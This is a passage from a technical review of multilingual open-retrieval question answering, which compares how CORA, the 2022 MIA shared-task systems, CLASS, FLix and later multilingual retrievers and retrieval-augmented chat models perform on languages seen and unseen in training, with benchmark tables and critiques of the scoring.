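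Closely related languages give a better comparison. Swedish, Danish and Norwegian fall into three different groups but scored similarly, at 30.9, 30.4 and 29.2. The results table lists German among the languages with swapped names, but the appendix leaves it out of the 15 languages that received them. German scored 30.2, about the same as French at 30.8.

This may mean that the extra training did little for Swedish, or that Norwegian benefited from the Swedish data. Asai and colleagues tested part of the second possibility by removing the Spanish, Swedish and Indonesian passages from the search collection. The score fell by 1.0 point in Danish, 0.6 in Portuguese and 3.4 in Malay, which is closely related to Indonesian. Passages in a related language help somewhat, but the test doesn't measure what the networks learned from related languages in training.

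### What the translation pipeline shows

The translation pipeline's retriever and reader worked only in English, so CORA's training data can't have affected the pipeline's scores. Yet the four groups rank in the same order by average score in both systems. That order must therefore come largely from something other than CORA's training data, such as how well software translates each language or how many accepted answers match the English ones.

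CORA's lead over the pipeline is more informative than its raw score. The lead is 3.0 points in the annotated group, 5.8 in the group with mined passages, 4.3 in the names-only group and 5.5 in the unseen group. If CORA's training had mostly helped the languages it covered, we would expect the smallest lead in the unseen group. That group's lead is instead the second largest, which is good evidence that the training carried over to unseen languages. The evidence is not conclusive, because the pipeline's quality also varies between languages. The pipeline used free translation models, and for Malay and Khmer it had to rely on a general multilingual model. In Malay it scored 12.6 against CORA's 27.8, and part of that difference is probably due to bad translation.

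The pipeline beat CORA in two languages, English (43.3 against 40.6) and Arabic (16.0 against 12.8), but across all 26 languages CORA averaged 21.8 and the pipeline 17.1. CORA's generator scored only 4.5 without retrieved passages, so its performance depended heavily on retrieval.

CORA's lead was far larger on XOR-TyDi QA. It scored 43.5, against 18.7 for the best published system, which combined Google's search and translation services with an English question-answering system. All seven languages in that dataset have annotated training data. Training data seems to have helped most when the test questions resembled the training questions.

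### How often the retriever finds the answer

A system can fail because it doesn't find the fact or because it can't write the answer. To separate the two, Asai and colleagues measured recall, the share of questions for which at least one of the top ten passages contains an accepted answer in any of MKQA's languages. They compared CORA's retriever with one trained only on English questions and passages. Both started from multilingual BERT, so the comparison comes close to training the same system with and without the extra languages.

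| Language | CORA's retriever trained on its passages | Recall, English training only | Recall, CORA | CORA's F1 on MKQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | yes | 63.1 | 63.4 | 32.0 |
| Finnish | yes | 53.1 | 60.9 | 26.8 |
| Russian | yes | 49.1 | 54.0 | 19.8 |
| Japanese | yes | 32.9 | 42.0 | 19.7 |
| Thai | yes | 29.4 | 28.0 | 8.5 |
| Malay | no | 58.0 | 63.4 | 27.8 |
| Portuguese | no | 56.8 | 62.6 | 28.4 |
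| Turkish | no | 44.0 | 55.4 | 22.2 |
| Chinese (Hong Kong) | no | 39.4 | 42.3 | 6.7 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | no | 36.3 | 40.6 | 5.2 |
| Khmer | no | 23.4 | 25.1 | 5.8 |

The multilingual training raised recall by an average of 4.1 points in the five languages whose passages it included and 5.3 points in the six it left out. Turkish gained the most, 11.4 points. With 350 questions per language, a single recall figure could be off by about five points, so the small changes in Spanish and Thai are probably noise. These results don't suggest that the retriever needed to train on a language to improve in it.

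Malay, which the retriever never trained on, had the same recall as Spanish. Khmer had the lowest recall in the table, followed by Thai, even though the retriever had trained on Thai passages. The embeddings of these two languages lay far from the others (see section one), so the retriever returned mostly Thai passages for both. Thai makes up only about 1% of the collection, but 99.4% of the passages retrieved for Thai questions were in Thai, as were 58.1% of those for Khmer questions. A Thai speaker who asked about an American television series was therefore searching Thai Wikipedia almost exclusively. When the researchers restricted CORA to English Wikipedia, its F1 in Thai rose from 6.3 to 8.3 on a sample of 350 questions.

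Chinese has almost the same recall as Japanese but an F1 about a quarter as high, so it needs a different explanation. The generator had trained on Japanese answers and not on Chinese ones, so the gap may be a real effect of being unseen. The scoring probably exaggerates it, however. On exact match the gap is much smaller, with Japanese at 7.4 and Simplified Chinese at 4.1. F1, which gives partial credit, raises Japanese to 19.7 but Chinese only to 5.2. This would happen if the scoring program split Japanese answers into words but treated each Chinese answer as a single word.

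The results of the 2022 competition support this interpretation. The organisers added 3.4 million Chinese passages to the collection and used a tool to split Chinese answers into words. MIA (2022), the competition's code repository, lists Chinese scores of 13.1 and 13.7 for two versions of CORA, but their exact match scores were only 6.1 and 5.7. Most of the improvement over 5.2 therefore seems to have come from partial credit.

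### What each part of CORA contributes

Asai and colleagues also tested CORA with one part changed at a time. The table gives average F1 on the development questions of XOR-TyDi QA and on 350 MKQA questions per language.

| Version | XOR-TyDi QA | MKQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full CORA | 31.4 | 22.3 |
| Only the initial annotated data, without mining | 27.9 | 17.3 |
| Retriever trained only on English | 24.3 | 17.9 |
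| Search in English Wikipedia only | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Reader that copies text from a passage, then machine translation | 11.2 | 12.2 |

Searching only English Wikipedia lowered the score by 12.3 points on the native speakers' questions but by only 1.8 on MKQA, whose questions were originally English searches. The MKQA results are therefore weak evidence of how much a Finnish or Telugu speaker gains from a search of Wikipedia in their own language. Replacing the generator with a reader that copies a span of text and a program that translates it lowered scores the most on both sets.

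Mining appears to be worth five points on MKQA, but results in the competition's repository cast some doubt on that. There, CORA scored 17.4 on MKQA with the mining rounds and 18.1 without them. On XOR-TyDi QA, it scored 39.8 with them and 38.9 without. The two versions were trained on somewhat different data, so this isn't a clean test either. But the version without mining rounds still used the swapped names, so much of the gain in the first experiment may come from teaching the generator to write names in many languages, rather than from the whole procedure.

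### Right answers in the wrong language

Native or bilingual speakers then sorted 50 of CORA's wrong MKQA answers by cause in each of three languages.

| Cause of error (%) | Japanese | Spanish | Chinese (Simplified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval error | 28 | 48 | 70 |
| Right answer in the wrong language | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong answer despite good passages | 22 | 36 | 4 |
| Fault in the accepted answers | 22 | 12 | 4 |
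| Unclear question | 10 | 4 | 12 |

One Japanese question asked who played the father in *Malcolm in the Middle*. CORA retrieved an English passage containing the right name and answered "Bryan Cranston" in Latin letters. It scored zero because the accepted answer was the name in Japanese script. Such questions are harder in Japanese than in Spanish because the generator has to write the name in Japanese from an English text, and a foreign name can have several Japanese spellings.

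Such cases, together with faults in the accepted answers, make up 40% of the Japanese errors (20 answers) and 12% of the Spanish ones (6 answers). These shares are rough because the counts are small. Still, many Japanese users would have got the fact they wanted, so the gap in useful answers between Spanish and Japanese is probably smaller than the gap in F1.

Retrieval was the largest source of error in all three languages. The Chinese share is especially high because CORA's collection had no Chinese passages, so CORA had to find every answer in another language. Retrieval across languages can still work, even between distant ones. A Spanish speaker checked 25 Norwegian questions for which CORA had retrieved Spanish passages and judged the passages relevant in 24 cases. For a question about who played Mary Magdalene in *Jesus Christ Superstar*, the Spanish passage named Yvonne Elliman.

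### The 2022 shared task

Asai and colleagues' shared task for the 2022 Workshop on Multilingual Information Access covered 16 languages. Eight had training data: English, Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu. Six had none: Spanish, Swedish, Malay, Turkish, Khmer and Simplified Chinese. The organisers revealed the last two, Tamil and Tagalog, two weeks before the deadline so that teams couldn't prepare for them.

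The Tamil and Tagalog tests are smaller and easier than the others. Each has 350 questions, and every answer is a person, place or thing with a Wikipedia article in that language. A Tamil score therefore can't be compared directly with a Korean one, but different teams' scores in the same language can be compared.

The table gives average MKQA scores for the six languages with training data and the six without, followed by scores for the two surprise languages.

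| System | With training data | Without | Tagalog | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (based on CORA) | 17.8 | 20.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Texttron | 21.4 | 21.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| mLUKE+FiD | 21.6 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| CMUmQA | 23.8 | 24.7 | 26.4 | 2.7 |
| ZusammenQA | 16.3 | 19.3 | 11.1 | 0.0 |

All five systems scored higher in the languages without training data. Some teams made artificial data for those languages. Agarwal, Tripathi and colleagues (2022) at Carnegie Mellon University deliberately made none for CMUmQA, the system described in *Zero-shot cross-lingual open domain question answering*, but it shows the same pattern. As with CORA, the reason is probably the mix of languages. Four of the six languages without training data use the Latin alphabet, compared with two of the six with it.

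Finding facts in another language was still difficult even with training data. On XOR-TyDi QA, where every language had training data, Texttron scored 58.8 on questions answerable from Wikipedia in the speaker's own language and 27.2 on questions that needed English evidence.

The final score was the average of the XOR-TyDi QA and MKQA averages, and the two surprise languages, Tamil and Tagalog, each counted as much as English in the MKQA average. According to the MIA Workshop's results page, *Shared Task on Cross-lingual Open-Retrieval QA* (2022), Texttron won with 32.0, ahead of mLUKE+FiD at 31.6 and CMUmQA at 31.5. Without the surprise languages, Texttron's lead would have been wider and CMUmQA would have come second.

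CORA's generator reads the question and all the passages as one long input. Both runners-up instead used a newer method, fusion-in-decoder, in which the generator processes each passage separately with the question and combines the results only when it writes the answer. This change raised Agarwal and colleagues' English development score from 27.9 to 39.7. They also added a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together and reorders the 200 passages that the retriever found. The reranker raised recall in all 12 MKQA languages, including the six without training data.

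*ZusammenQA* (2022) describes a different approach, which included machine-translating training data into the target languages. The organisers report that this improved the team's system, but the final submission scored slightly below the baseline.

### How one team coped with Tamil

The baseline scored 0.0 in Tamil, so no word in its answers to 350 questions matched an accepted answer. It scored 12.8 in Tagalog, which also had no training data. The gap is probably because Tagalog uses the Latin alphabet, so a name copied from an English passage often earns credit in Tagalog but not in Tamil.

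Agarwal and colleagues noticed that their system often gave the correct name in English instead of the question's language, so they added a final step that looks up English answers in Wikidata and replaces them with the name in that language. *Pivot Through English* (2020) had already reported that Wikidata worked better than machine translation for MKQA's short answers. On the development questions, the step raised the score from 6.5 to 14.8 in Korean, from 14.6 to 22.7 in Russian, from 14.9 to 21.5 in Japanese, from 10.6 to 16.2 in Chinese and from 9.3 to 14.2 in Arabic. It changed the score by less than a point in languages that use the Latin alphabet. Four of the five languages that gained had annotated training data, but the system evidently hadn't learned from it to write foreign names in those languages' scripts.

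But the team had collected Wikidata names only for the languages of the development set. These did not include Tamil, on which the system scored 2.7.

mLUKE+FiD, which Tu and Padmanabhan (2022), in *MIA 2022 Shared Task Submission*, built at Apple, was the only system that coped with both surprise languages. The organisers put its Tamil score of 20.8 down partly to the Tamil Wikipedia passages that the two had added to the search collection. This explanation doesn't hold up well, because Tu and Padmanabhan checked and found that only one of the 350 Tamil questions had a Tamil passage among those that reached the generator. The system answered from English passages.

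Two other changes are more plausible explanations. The first is in the generator's training. Half of that training used English questions with the answers replaced, as in CORA, by names in the competition's other languages. The organisers say that only one team adapted its system to the surprise languages, so Tamil names were probably included. This would have taught the generator to turn an English name into a Tamil one.

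The other change is in the retriever, where Tu and Padmanabhan replaced multilingual BERT with mLUKE, which was pretrained to predict Wikipedia entities as well as missing words. For a Tamil question asking whether Messi or Ronaldo had scored more goals, the top result with mLUKE was an English passage on the rivalry between the two, while with multilingual BERT it was an English passage about an unrelated footballer. Switching to mLUKE raised the score across the MKQA development languages by 1.85 points.

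Neither change worked in Khmer, where the system scored 2.4 against the baseline's 6.0. Its generator had trained on Khmer names and its collection included Khmer Wikipedia, but Tu and Padmanabhan point out that mLUKE's 24 pretraining languages don't include Khmer and that the retrieved passages were often irrelevant. Khmer also supplied only 3,101 of the generator's 275,990 training examples. Although Khmer was "seen" in fine-tuning, that seems to have been too little to make up for its absence from mLUKE's pretraining.

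### Answers that are the same in English

The organisers found that mLUKE+FiD's scores rise with the share of answers identical to the English ones, in an analysis that left out Khmer, Tamil and Tagalog. Malay, Swedish and Spanish have many identical answers and high scores, while Russian, Korean and Arabic have few and score low. Finnish scores lower than its share of identical answers would predict.

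The scores by answer type help explain the pattern. The table gives the percentage of questions that at least one of the four teams' systems answered with an exact match.

| Type of answer | English | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, place or thing | 58.2 | 53.2 | 34.4 | 15.8 |
| Date | 28.1 | 28.5 | 6.1 | 11.4 |
| Number | 27.1 | 29.8 | 21.3 | 25.7 |
| Yes or no | 33.0 | 32.0 | 79.4 | 75.3 |

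Chinese is only 1.4 points behind English on plain numbers, which look much the same in every language, but 42 points behind on names. If the systems mainly had trouble understanding Chinese questions or finding the right passages, we would expect them to do worse on numbers too. The gap therefore probably comes largely from difficulty writing names, although numbers are also more likely than names to match an accepted answer by chance.

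Japanese and Chinese score higher than their small overlap with English would suggest. The organisers attribute this to the systems' very good results on yes-or-no questions in both languages, but only 138 of the 6,758 questions, about 2%, are yes-or-no. Even if a system got 79% of these right in Japanese and none in Korean, that would add only 1.6 points to the Japanese average. mLUKE+FiD scored 20.5 in Japanese and 12.8 in Korean, so most of that gap needs another explanation. Partial credit is one possibility, since a long foreign name may earn points for the parts that match.

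## CLASS and modular adapters: training that carries over to languages left out

CORA used separate networks to search and to answer, and it still needed people to mark passages for its first round of training. Jiang and colleagues built CLASS, a single model that does both tasks and learns to search without anyone marking which passage holds the answer. Its best version averaged 29.1 on 20 languages of MKQA, against 21.8 for CORA. Further training on annotated questions in seven other languages lowered its score in all 20.

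### Learning to search from an English teacher

CLASS starts from mT5-large, a Google model whose pretraining text covered 101 languages. The lower layers of its encoder, the half of the network that reads, do the searching. The remaining layers read the retrieved passages and write the answer. CORA's retriever reduced a passage to one list of numbers, but CLASS keeps a list for every token and scores a passage like this:

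score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

The model compares each question token with every passage token, keeps the best match score for each question token and adds up these scores.

The first stage of CLASS's own pretraining uses fill-in-the-blank questions. A program blanks out a name, place or date in a sentence from English Wikipedia. It then follows Wikipedia's language links, as CORA's mining did, and looks in the linked article for a sentence with the same meaning. Jiang and colleagues collected 5.4 million such pairs, in 15 languages besides English.

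An English question-answering system, which had trained on Natural Questions, acts as the teacher. For each English question, it retrieves passages from English Wikipedia and gives each one a probability of being relevant. CLASS learns to give the same probabilities, both for the English question and for its counterpart in the other language. The penalty for a mismatch is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

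KL(P ‖ T) = Σ P(d) × log [ P(d) / T(d) ]

Here P(d) is CLASS's probability for passage d and T(d) is the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives two passages probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The penalty is 0.51 if CLASS gives them 0.5 each for the Finnish version of the question, and 0.04 if it gives them 0.8 and 0.2.

The full loss for this stage has three parts:

loss = L(answer) + 8 × [ L(teacher) + L(align) ]

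L(answer) = −log A(a | qᴱ) − log A(a | qᴸ)

L(teacher) = KL( P(qᴸ) ‖ T(qᴱ) ) + KL( P(qᴱ) ‖ T(qᴱ) )

L(align) = KL( P(qᴸ) ‖ P(qᴱ) ) + KL( A(qᴸ) ‖ A(qᴱ) )

In these formulas, qᴱ is the English question, qᴸ its counterpart in language L, and A the probability that CLASS gives to an answer a. L(answer) rewards the right answer in both languages, and L(teacher) brings CLASS's rankings closer to the teacher's. L(align) penalises CLASS for treating the two versions of a question differently. Retrieval got worse when the researchers removed L(align) or either version of the question.

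Fill-in-the-blank questions have some flaws. In one pair, the English sentence says that a boy's father sent him to a certain school in 1945, but the Japanese sentence doesn't mention the year, so blanking out "1945" doesn't produce a Japanese question about the year. In languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, the program leaves the sentence whole, so the question often contains the answer.

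A second stage therefore uses natural questions, in the seven languages of XOR-TyDi QA only. The answers are hyperlinked words in Wikipedia. ChatGPT rewrote a few sentences as questions, and a smaller language model, Llama 2 7B, followed those examples to produce most of the other questions, which number about a million. For instance, a Finnish sentence about Devin Townsend founding the metal band Strapping Young Lad in 1994 became a question about when he founded it. CLASS searches for passages itself at this stage. The retriever learns to rank highest the passages that received the most attention from the answer-writing layers, so it needs no teacher.

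Rewriting the fill-in-the-blank questions improved CLASS's answers on XOR-TyDi QA but made little difference to retrieval. Before any fine-tuning, its F1 was 18.4 with the rewriting and 7.2 without it.

### The test on 20 languages

After pretraining, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned CLASS on English questions from Natural Questions and then on XOR-TyDi QA. After each round, they tested it on the 20 MKQA languages that neither dataset covers. Seven of these (German, Spanish, French, Italian and the three kinds of Chinese) were in the fill-in-the-blank stage of pretraining. The other 13 were in none of CLASS's own training, although mT5 had been trained on text in all of them.

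| Language | In the fill-in-the-blank stage | F1 after pretraining only | F1 after English fine-tuning | F1 after XOR-TyDi QA as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | yes | 27.4 | 38.5 | 35.4 |
| Spanish | yes | 29.1 | 40.2 | 37.5 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | yes | 7.3 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Dutch | no | 27.0 | 38.6 | 36.1 |
| Danish | no | 24.9 | 37.6 | 33.4 |
| Swedish | no | 26.0 | 38.6 | 33.3 |
| Turkish | no | 22.8 | 30.9 | 29.3 |
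| Thai | no | 13.2 | 18.9 | 17.6 |
| Hebrew | no | 12.9 | 17.0 | 12.3 |
| Khmer | no | 9.3 | 16.2 | 10.2 |
| Average of all 20 | | 20.2 | 29.1 | 26.4 |

Fine-tuning on English raised the score in all 20 languages, by between 1.4 points (Simplified Chinese) and 12.7 (Danish). The researchers measured search separately, as the share of questions whose answer appears in the first 2,000 tokens of retrieved English text. That share rose from 50.3% to 56.1%, with a gain in every language. CORA's share was 41.1%.

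Fine-tuning on XOR-TyDi QA then lowered both measures in all 20 languages. Search fell to 54.6% and F1 to 26.4. Khmer lost more than a third of its F1, and Hebrew ended slightly below its score before any fine-tuning.

### Why more annotated data lowered the scores

Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that CLASS overfitted to the seven XOR-TyDi QA languages, improving on them at the expense of the rest. Its MKQA scores fell further as this fine-tuning went on, but they would fall in the same way if the problem were the questions rather than the languages. MKQA includes five of the seven languages, so a fall in Finnish scores during the fine-tuning, for example, would point to the questions. The researchers report scores only for the 20 unseen languages.

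Their own tests with parts of the pretraining removed are also evidence against a simple overfitting explanation. The table gives the average retrieval result over the 20 languages.

| Pretraining before fine-tuning | After English fine-tuning | After XOR-TyDi QA as well | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond mT5 | 45.0 | 52.2 | +7.2 |
| Fill-in-the-blank stage only | 54.4 | 53.9 | −0.5 |
| Both stages | 56.1 | 54.6 | −1.5 |

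In a model without CLASS's pretraining, the same annotated data improved search in all 20 languages, including Hebrew (from 32.5 to 44.8) and Simplified Chinese (from 37.8 to 47.3). Training on a few languages can therefore help many others, probably because it teaches the model to match non-English questions with English passages. CLASS had already learned this from its teacher, so the extra training could improve its search only a little and could still make it worse.

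The second explanation is that native speakers' questions in XOR-TyDi QA cover different topics from MKQA's English searches. This fits the results well, since the fine-tuning that lowered CLASS's MKQA score by 2.7 points raised its F1 on XOR-TyDi QA from 23.9 to 42.4. The difference in topics would also explain why English data helped so much, because MKQA's questions come from Natural Questions. If any of the test questions were among the 79,168 English ones used for fine-tuning, part of the gain comes from memorised facts.

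The third explanation is the form of the answers. Most MKQA answers are names that match an entry in Wikidata, while answers in XOR-TyDi QA can be any phrase from a text. The researchers found more free phrases in CLASS's answers after the last round of fine-tuning, though they give no count. Extra words lower token F1. In relative terms, F1 fell by 9% and search performance by only 3%, so most of the loss seems to have come after the search, as this explanation predicts. The form of the answers can't easily explain the loss in search, so topics probably played a part too.

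CLASS often can't turn English evidence into an answer in another language, a weakness described elsewhere in the paper that may also have contributed. On XOR-TyDi QA questions that need English evidence, F1 was 41.0 when the retrieved text contained the answer in both English and the question's language, but 13.5 when it contained only the English form. For a Telugu question about the lead actor in the film *Oxygen*, CLASS ranked the right English passage first, but it answered "Gopichand" in English and gave a different name in Telugu. Training on XOR-TyDi QA may strengthen this dependence on text in the user's language, because such text answers about half of that dataset's questions, whereas MKQA usually requires English sources.

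Annotated data still helps the languages it covers. After fine-tuning on five XOR-TyDi QA examples, CLASS improved in each of the seven languages, from an average of 23.9 to 28.3. (The paper gives 29.8, which doesn't match its scores by language.) Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, two general-purpose models from 2024, averaged 20.5 and 20.2 when prompted with the same five examples and with passages that CLASS had retrieved.

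### How German helped its relatives

The fill-in-the-blank stage covered eight languages beyond the seven in XOR-TyDi QA: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Chinese, Tamil, Malayalam and Kannada. When Jiang and colleagues left these eight out, the average score on XOR-TyDi QA didn't change, but some languages scored lower. Telugu had benefited from related languages such as Tamil, and Japanese from Chinese. Danish, Dutch and Norwegian, which were in neither stage, also did better with the extra languages, which the researchers attribute to German.

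That is plausible, but the comparison removes all eight languages at once, so Spanish or French could have contributed. The paper also groups Dutch, Danish and Norwegian as West Germanic, but Danish and Norwegian are North Germanic. Still, Dutch matched German in the table above even though CLASS's training included no Dutch data. This matters for languages with small Wikipedias, because CLASS's method needs articles with links to English ones. A developer could instead train on a related language with a larger Wikipedia.

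### Separate add-ons for tasks and languages

In CLASS, every language shares the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so training on Korean also changes how the model handles Khmer. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Generalization across Languages and Tasks using Featurized Low-Rank Mixtures*, tried to keep such effects apart. Their method, FLix, extends a common technique known as LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on:

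W = W₀ + AB

W₀ is a table of the original weights, and A and B are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W₀. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If A has six columns and B has six rows, training has to set only 12,000 numbers.

LoRA applies the same add-on to every input. FLix has one for each task and one for each language, and it adds up those that apply:

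W(x) = W₀ + Σ fᵢ(x) AᵢBᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is 1 if input x has feature i, such as "Bengali" or "question answering", and 0 otherwise. A model trained on question answering in French and on another task in Bengali can answer Bengali questions by combining the question-answering and Bengali add-ons. A language missing from training has no add-on, so FLix uses only the one for the task. To prepare the model for this, the researchers switched off a random part of the add-ons during training, with a probability of 0.7.

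The test covered 18 languages, mostly from India, that were absent from all the fine-tuning data. The base model was Google's PaLM 2 Small. The fine-tuning data included cross-lingual question answering in six languages, among them Bengali and Telugu, along with translation and other tasks in more languages. The benchmark, XTREME-UP, supplies the passage with each question, which makes it much easier than MKQA.

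| Language | LoRA, language left out | FLix, language left out | FLix, language in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 79.6 | 82.5 | 77.8 |
| Urdu | 78.5 | 79.9 | 77.6 |
| Malayalam | 81.4 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| Manipuri | 52.9 | 59.0 | 63.4 |
| Bodo | 41.0 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Average of all 18 | 74.7 | 77.2 | 75.0 |

FLix beat LoRA in 17 of the 18 languages, but by only 2.5 points on average. The last column comes from a separate run that trained only on question answering in these languages. Sixteen of the 18 scored lower in that run than when the researchers left them out, probably because the training that left them out also included other tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that it is better to omit a language. It does suggest that leaving a language out lowers accuracy only slightly when training covers close relatives, such as Bengali for Assamese. Only Manipuri and Bodo did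 better with training data of their own. They had the lowest scores and are the only Tibeto-Burman languages among the 18.

FLix's largest reported gain, 14.2 points over the best LoRA version, is doubtful. It comes from semantic parsing (turning a request into a structured command) in nine languages left out of that task's training data. The appendix gives FLix exactly the same scores in all nine languages whether or not they were left out, on both the validation and test questions. The most likely cause is a copying error. The results for the 18 languages don't have this problem.

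### What has replaced these systems

Researchers now often use a ready-made multilingual retriever instead of training their own. For example, *All Languages Matter* uses BGE-M3, which can encode all the languages in its experiments. Developers train these retrievers on so many languages that MKQA may contain no unseen ones. *Conan-Embedding-v2* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to translate English search questions into 25 other languages, which together with English cover every language in MKQA.

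The table shows how often the right English passage was among the first 20 results, for three retrievers that Li and colleagues compared. The oldest, mDPR, has the same basic design as CORA's retriever.

| Language | Share of Conan's cross-language training data | mDPR | BGE-M3 | Conan-embedding-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 2% | 53.8 | 72.3 | 78.4 |
| Norwegian | 1% | 55.2 | 71.6 | 76.9 |
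| Thai | 2% | 40.9 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Turkish | 2% | 45.5 | 69.6 | 75.8 |
| German | 5% | 53.2 | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 12% | 50.1 | 67.3 | 70.4 |
| Korean | 3% | 36.8 | 63.3 | 67.5 |
| Hebrew | 1% | 34.0 | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| Arabic | 3% | 33.8 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Khmer | 1% | 20.6 | 59.5 | 62.4 |
| Average of 25 versions | | 47.9 | 68.8 | 72.4 |

The gap between the best and worst languages shrank from 36 points with mDPR to 13 with BGE-M3, then grew to 16 with Conan-embedding-v2. Thai, one of CORA's weakest languages, now scores above German, as does Turkish. Li and colleagues suggest that similarity to English matters more than the amount of training data. A language's share of the training data does predict little, but similarity to English doesn't explain the Thai and Turkish results either. The absolute scores may be somewhat high, because Conan-embedding-v2 was also trained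 on Natural Questions.

A retriever with a good average can still do badly in one language. Multilingual-E5-large, another retriever in the comparison, scored 69.7 in Thai but only 18.3 in Khmer, where it did worse than mDPR.

*MILCO* (Nguyen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) still uses an English retriever as the teacher. MILCO turns text in any language into a weighted list of English words. For a Vietnamese question about Tesla's net worth, the list starts with "tesla", "worth", "price" and "net". It learned this by imitating the English retriever's word lists on 594 million pairs of English sentences and their translations. On MIRACL, a search test in 18 languages, it scored 69.4 with this training stage and 59.2 without it. Some names, such as the Chinese app Momo, have no good English equivalent, so MILCO can also keep words from the original text, which raised the score to 72.3.

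On MKQA, MILCO found the answer in its first 100 results for 76.6% of questions, averaged over 25 language versions. BGE-M3's standard version reached 75.1%, and Qwen3-Embed-8B, which is about 14 times the size of MILCO, reached 67.9%, so a larger model doesn't make up for weak training across languages. Size also helps little, at least on the Polish MKQA task in *Parameter-Efficient Retrievers for Polish and European Languages* (2026), where a Polish retriever with 32 million weights scored 56.7 and one with a billion scored 58.2. A European retriever with 435 million weights scored 58.7 and a Polish one of similar size scored 58.9, so covering more languages made almost no difference on this task.

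Other researchers still work on the harder case, in which only English has annotated search data. In *Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Zero-Shot Multilingual Dense Retrieval*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that on a search test in 14 languages, mDPR trained on English data scored 31.4 in English and between 12.3 and 16.7 in the others. Their method splits each embedding into a part for meaning and a part for language, and searches with the meaning part alone. It trains the meaning part on translated sentence pairs. For a language without such pairs, it uses ordinary sentences and requires each one to be equally close to both halves of a translated pair from other languages. They report gains over several earlier methods, both for languages with much data and for those with little.

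A retriever can also be good at finding passages in the question's language without searching well across languages. *MLAIRE* (2026) compares 33 retrievers on collections that hold the same passage in many languages. Several, including the multilingual E5 family, often found the version in the question's language but missed many of the versions in other languages. A Khmer speaker needs passages in other languages whenever the answer is missing from Khmer Wikipedia.

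## General-purpose language models given retrieved documents

By 2024, many researchers had stopped training their own question-answering systems. Instead, they put passages found by a ready-made multilingual retriever into a chat model's prompt and told the model to answer. Nobody trains such a system on the task in any language, so an "unseen" language is now one missing from the chat model's pretraining and fine-tuning. Builders also have less control over the answers, because a chat model depends on its instructions to give only a name in the right language, which CORA's generator had learned to do.

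### Thirteen languages without task training

Chirkova and colleagues at NAVER LABS Europe built the baseline that most later studies copy. The retriever, BGE-M3, finds 50 passages, a reranker picks the best five, and a chat model reads those five along with the question. Their main chat model was Cohere's Command-R, which has 35 billion weights. Cohere officially supports ten of the 13 test languages. Of the other three, it used Russian in pretraining but not in instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses), and used Finnish and Thai in neither.

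The table gives character 3-gram recall on MKQA. The columns differ only in which Wikipedia the system searched.

| Language | In Command-R's training | No search | English | Question's language | All 13 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | both stages | 58.4 | 70.2 | – | 68.5 |
| Spanish | both stages | 52.5 | 63.3 | 57.3 | 67.1 |
| German | both stages | 47.8 | 64.6 | 54.8 | 66.9 |
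| Portuguese | both stages | 48.4 | 62.3 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| Italian | both stages | 51.5 | 61.2 | 56.8 | 66.3 |
| French | both stages | 48.4 | 62.6 | 56.3 | 66.2 |
| Finnish | neither | 29.7 | 55.8 | 45.2 | 60.7 |
| Russian | pretraining only | 38.1 | 55.0 | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| Arabic | both stages | 26.4 | 45.9 | 36.3 | 48.2 |
| Japanese | both stages | 31.7 | 42.7 | 28.8 | 42.1 |
| Korean | both stages | 21.5 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 38.1 |
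| Chinese | both stages | 21.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 | 31.0 |
| Thai | neither | 12.4 | 23.7 | 10.1 | 24.5 |

Searching all 13 Wikipedias raised Command-R's score in every language. Finnish gained the most, 31 points, and scored higher than four languages that Cohere supports. Thai, which was also absent from the official training, scored lowest. Command-R already scored 29.7 in Finnish without searching, so either its training text included some Finnish or many of the answers are names that look the same in English.

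English Wikipedia was a better source than Wikipedia in the question's language for all 12 non-English languages, as one would expect of questions that began as English searches. On XOR-TyDi QA the order reversed. Arabic scored 65.5 with Arabic Wikipedia and 52.9 with English Wikipedia.

In Thai and Japanese, searching Wikipedia in the question's language gave worse results on MKQA than not searching, and in Chinese it added only 1.1 points. The passages in these three languages held only 100 characters each, which is probably part of the reason but not all of it, since searching Japanese Wikipedia added nine points for Japanese questions on XOR-TyDi QA.

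### The search prefers some languages

A retriever should rank a passage by whether it answers the question, whatever its language. Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, tested this by translating the retrieved passages into a chosen language and ranking them again. If a passage climbs after translation into English, the retriever favours English. Their measure, MLRS, adds up the climbs and divides by the largest possible total:

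MLRS = 100 × Σ max(old rank − new rank, 0) / Σ (old rank − 1)

If translation moves one passage from third place to first and another from fifth to fourth, the score is 100 × (2 + 1) / (2 + 4) = 50.

For English questions, passages translated into English scored 56.0, and passages translated into any of seven other languages scored between 33 and 37. For Korean questions, English scored 43.5, Korean 41.2 and Japanese 37.2. When BGE-M3 ranked the passages, English scored higher than the question's own language for all seven non-English languages, by 0.2 points (Japanese) to 7.5 points (Portuguese). Because the measure ignores passages that fall in the ranking, even a random reshuffle would score well above zero, so a score of 33 may not indicate any preference.

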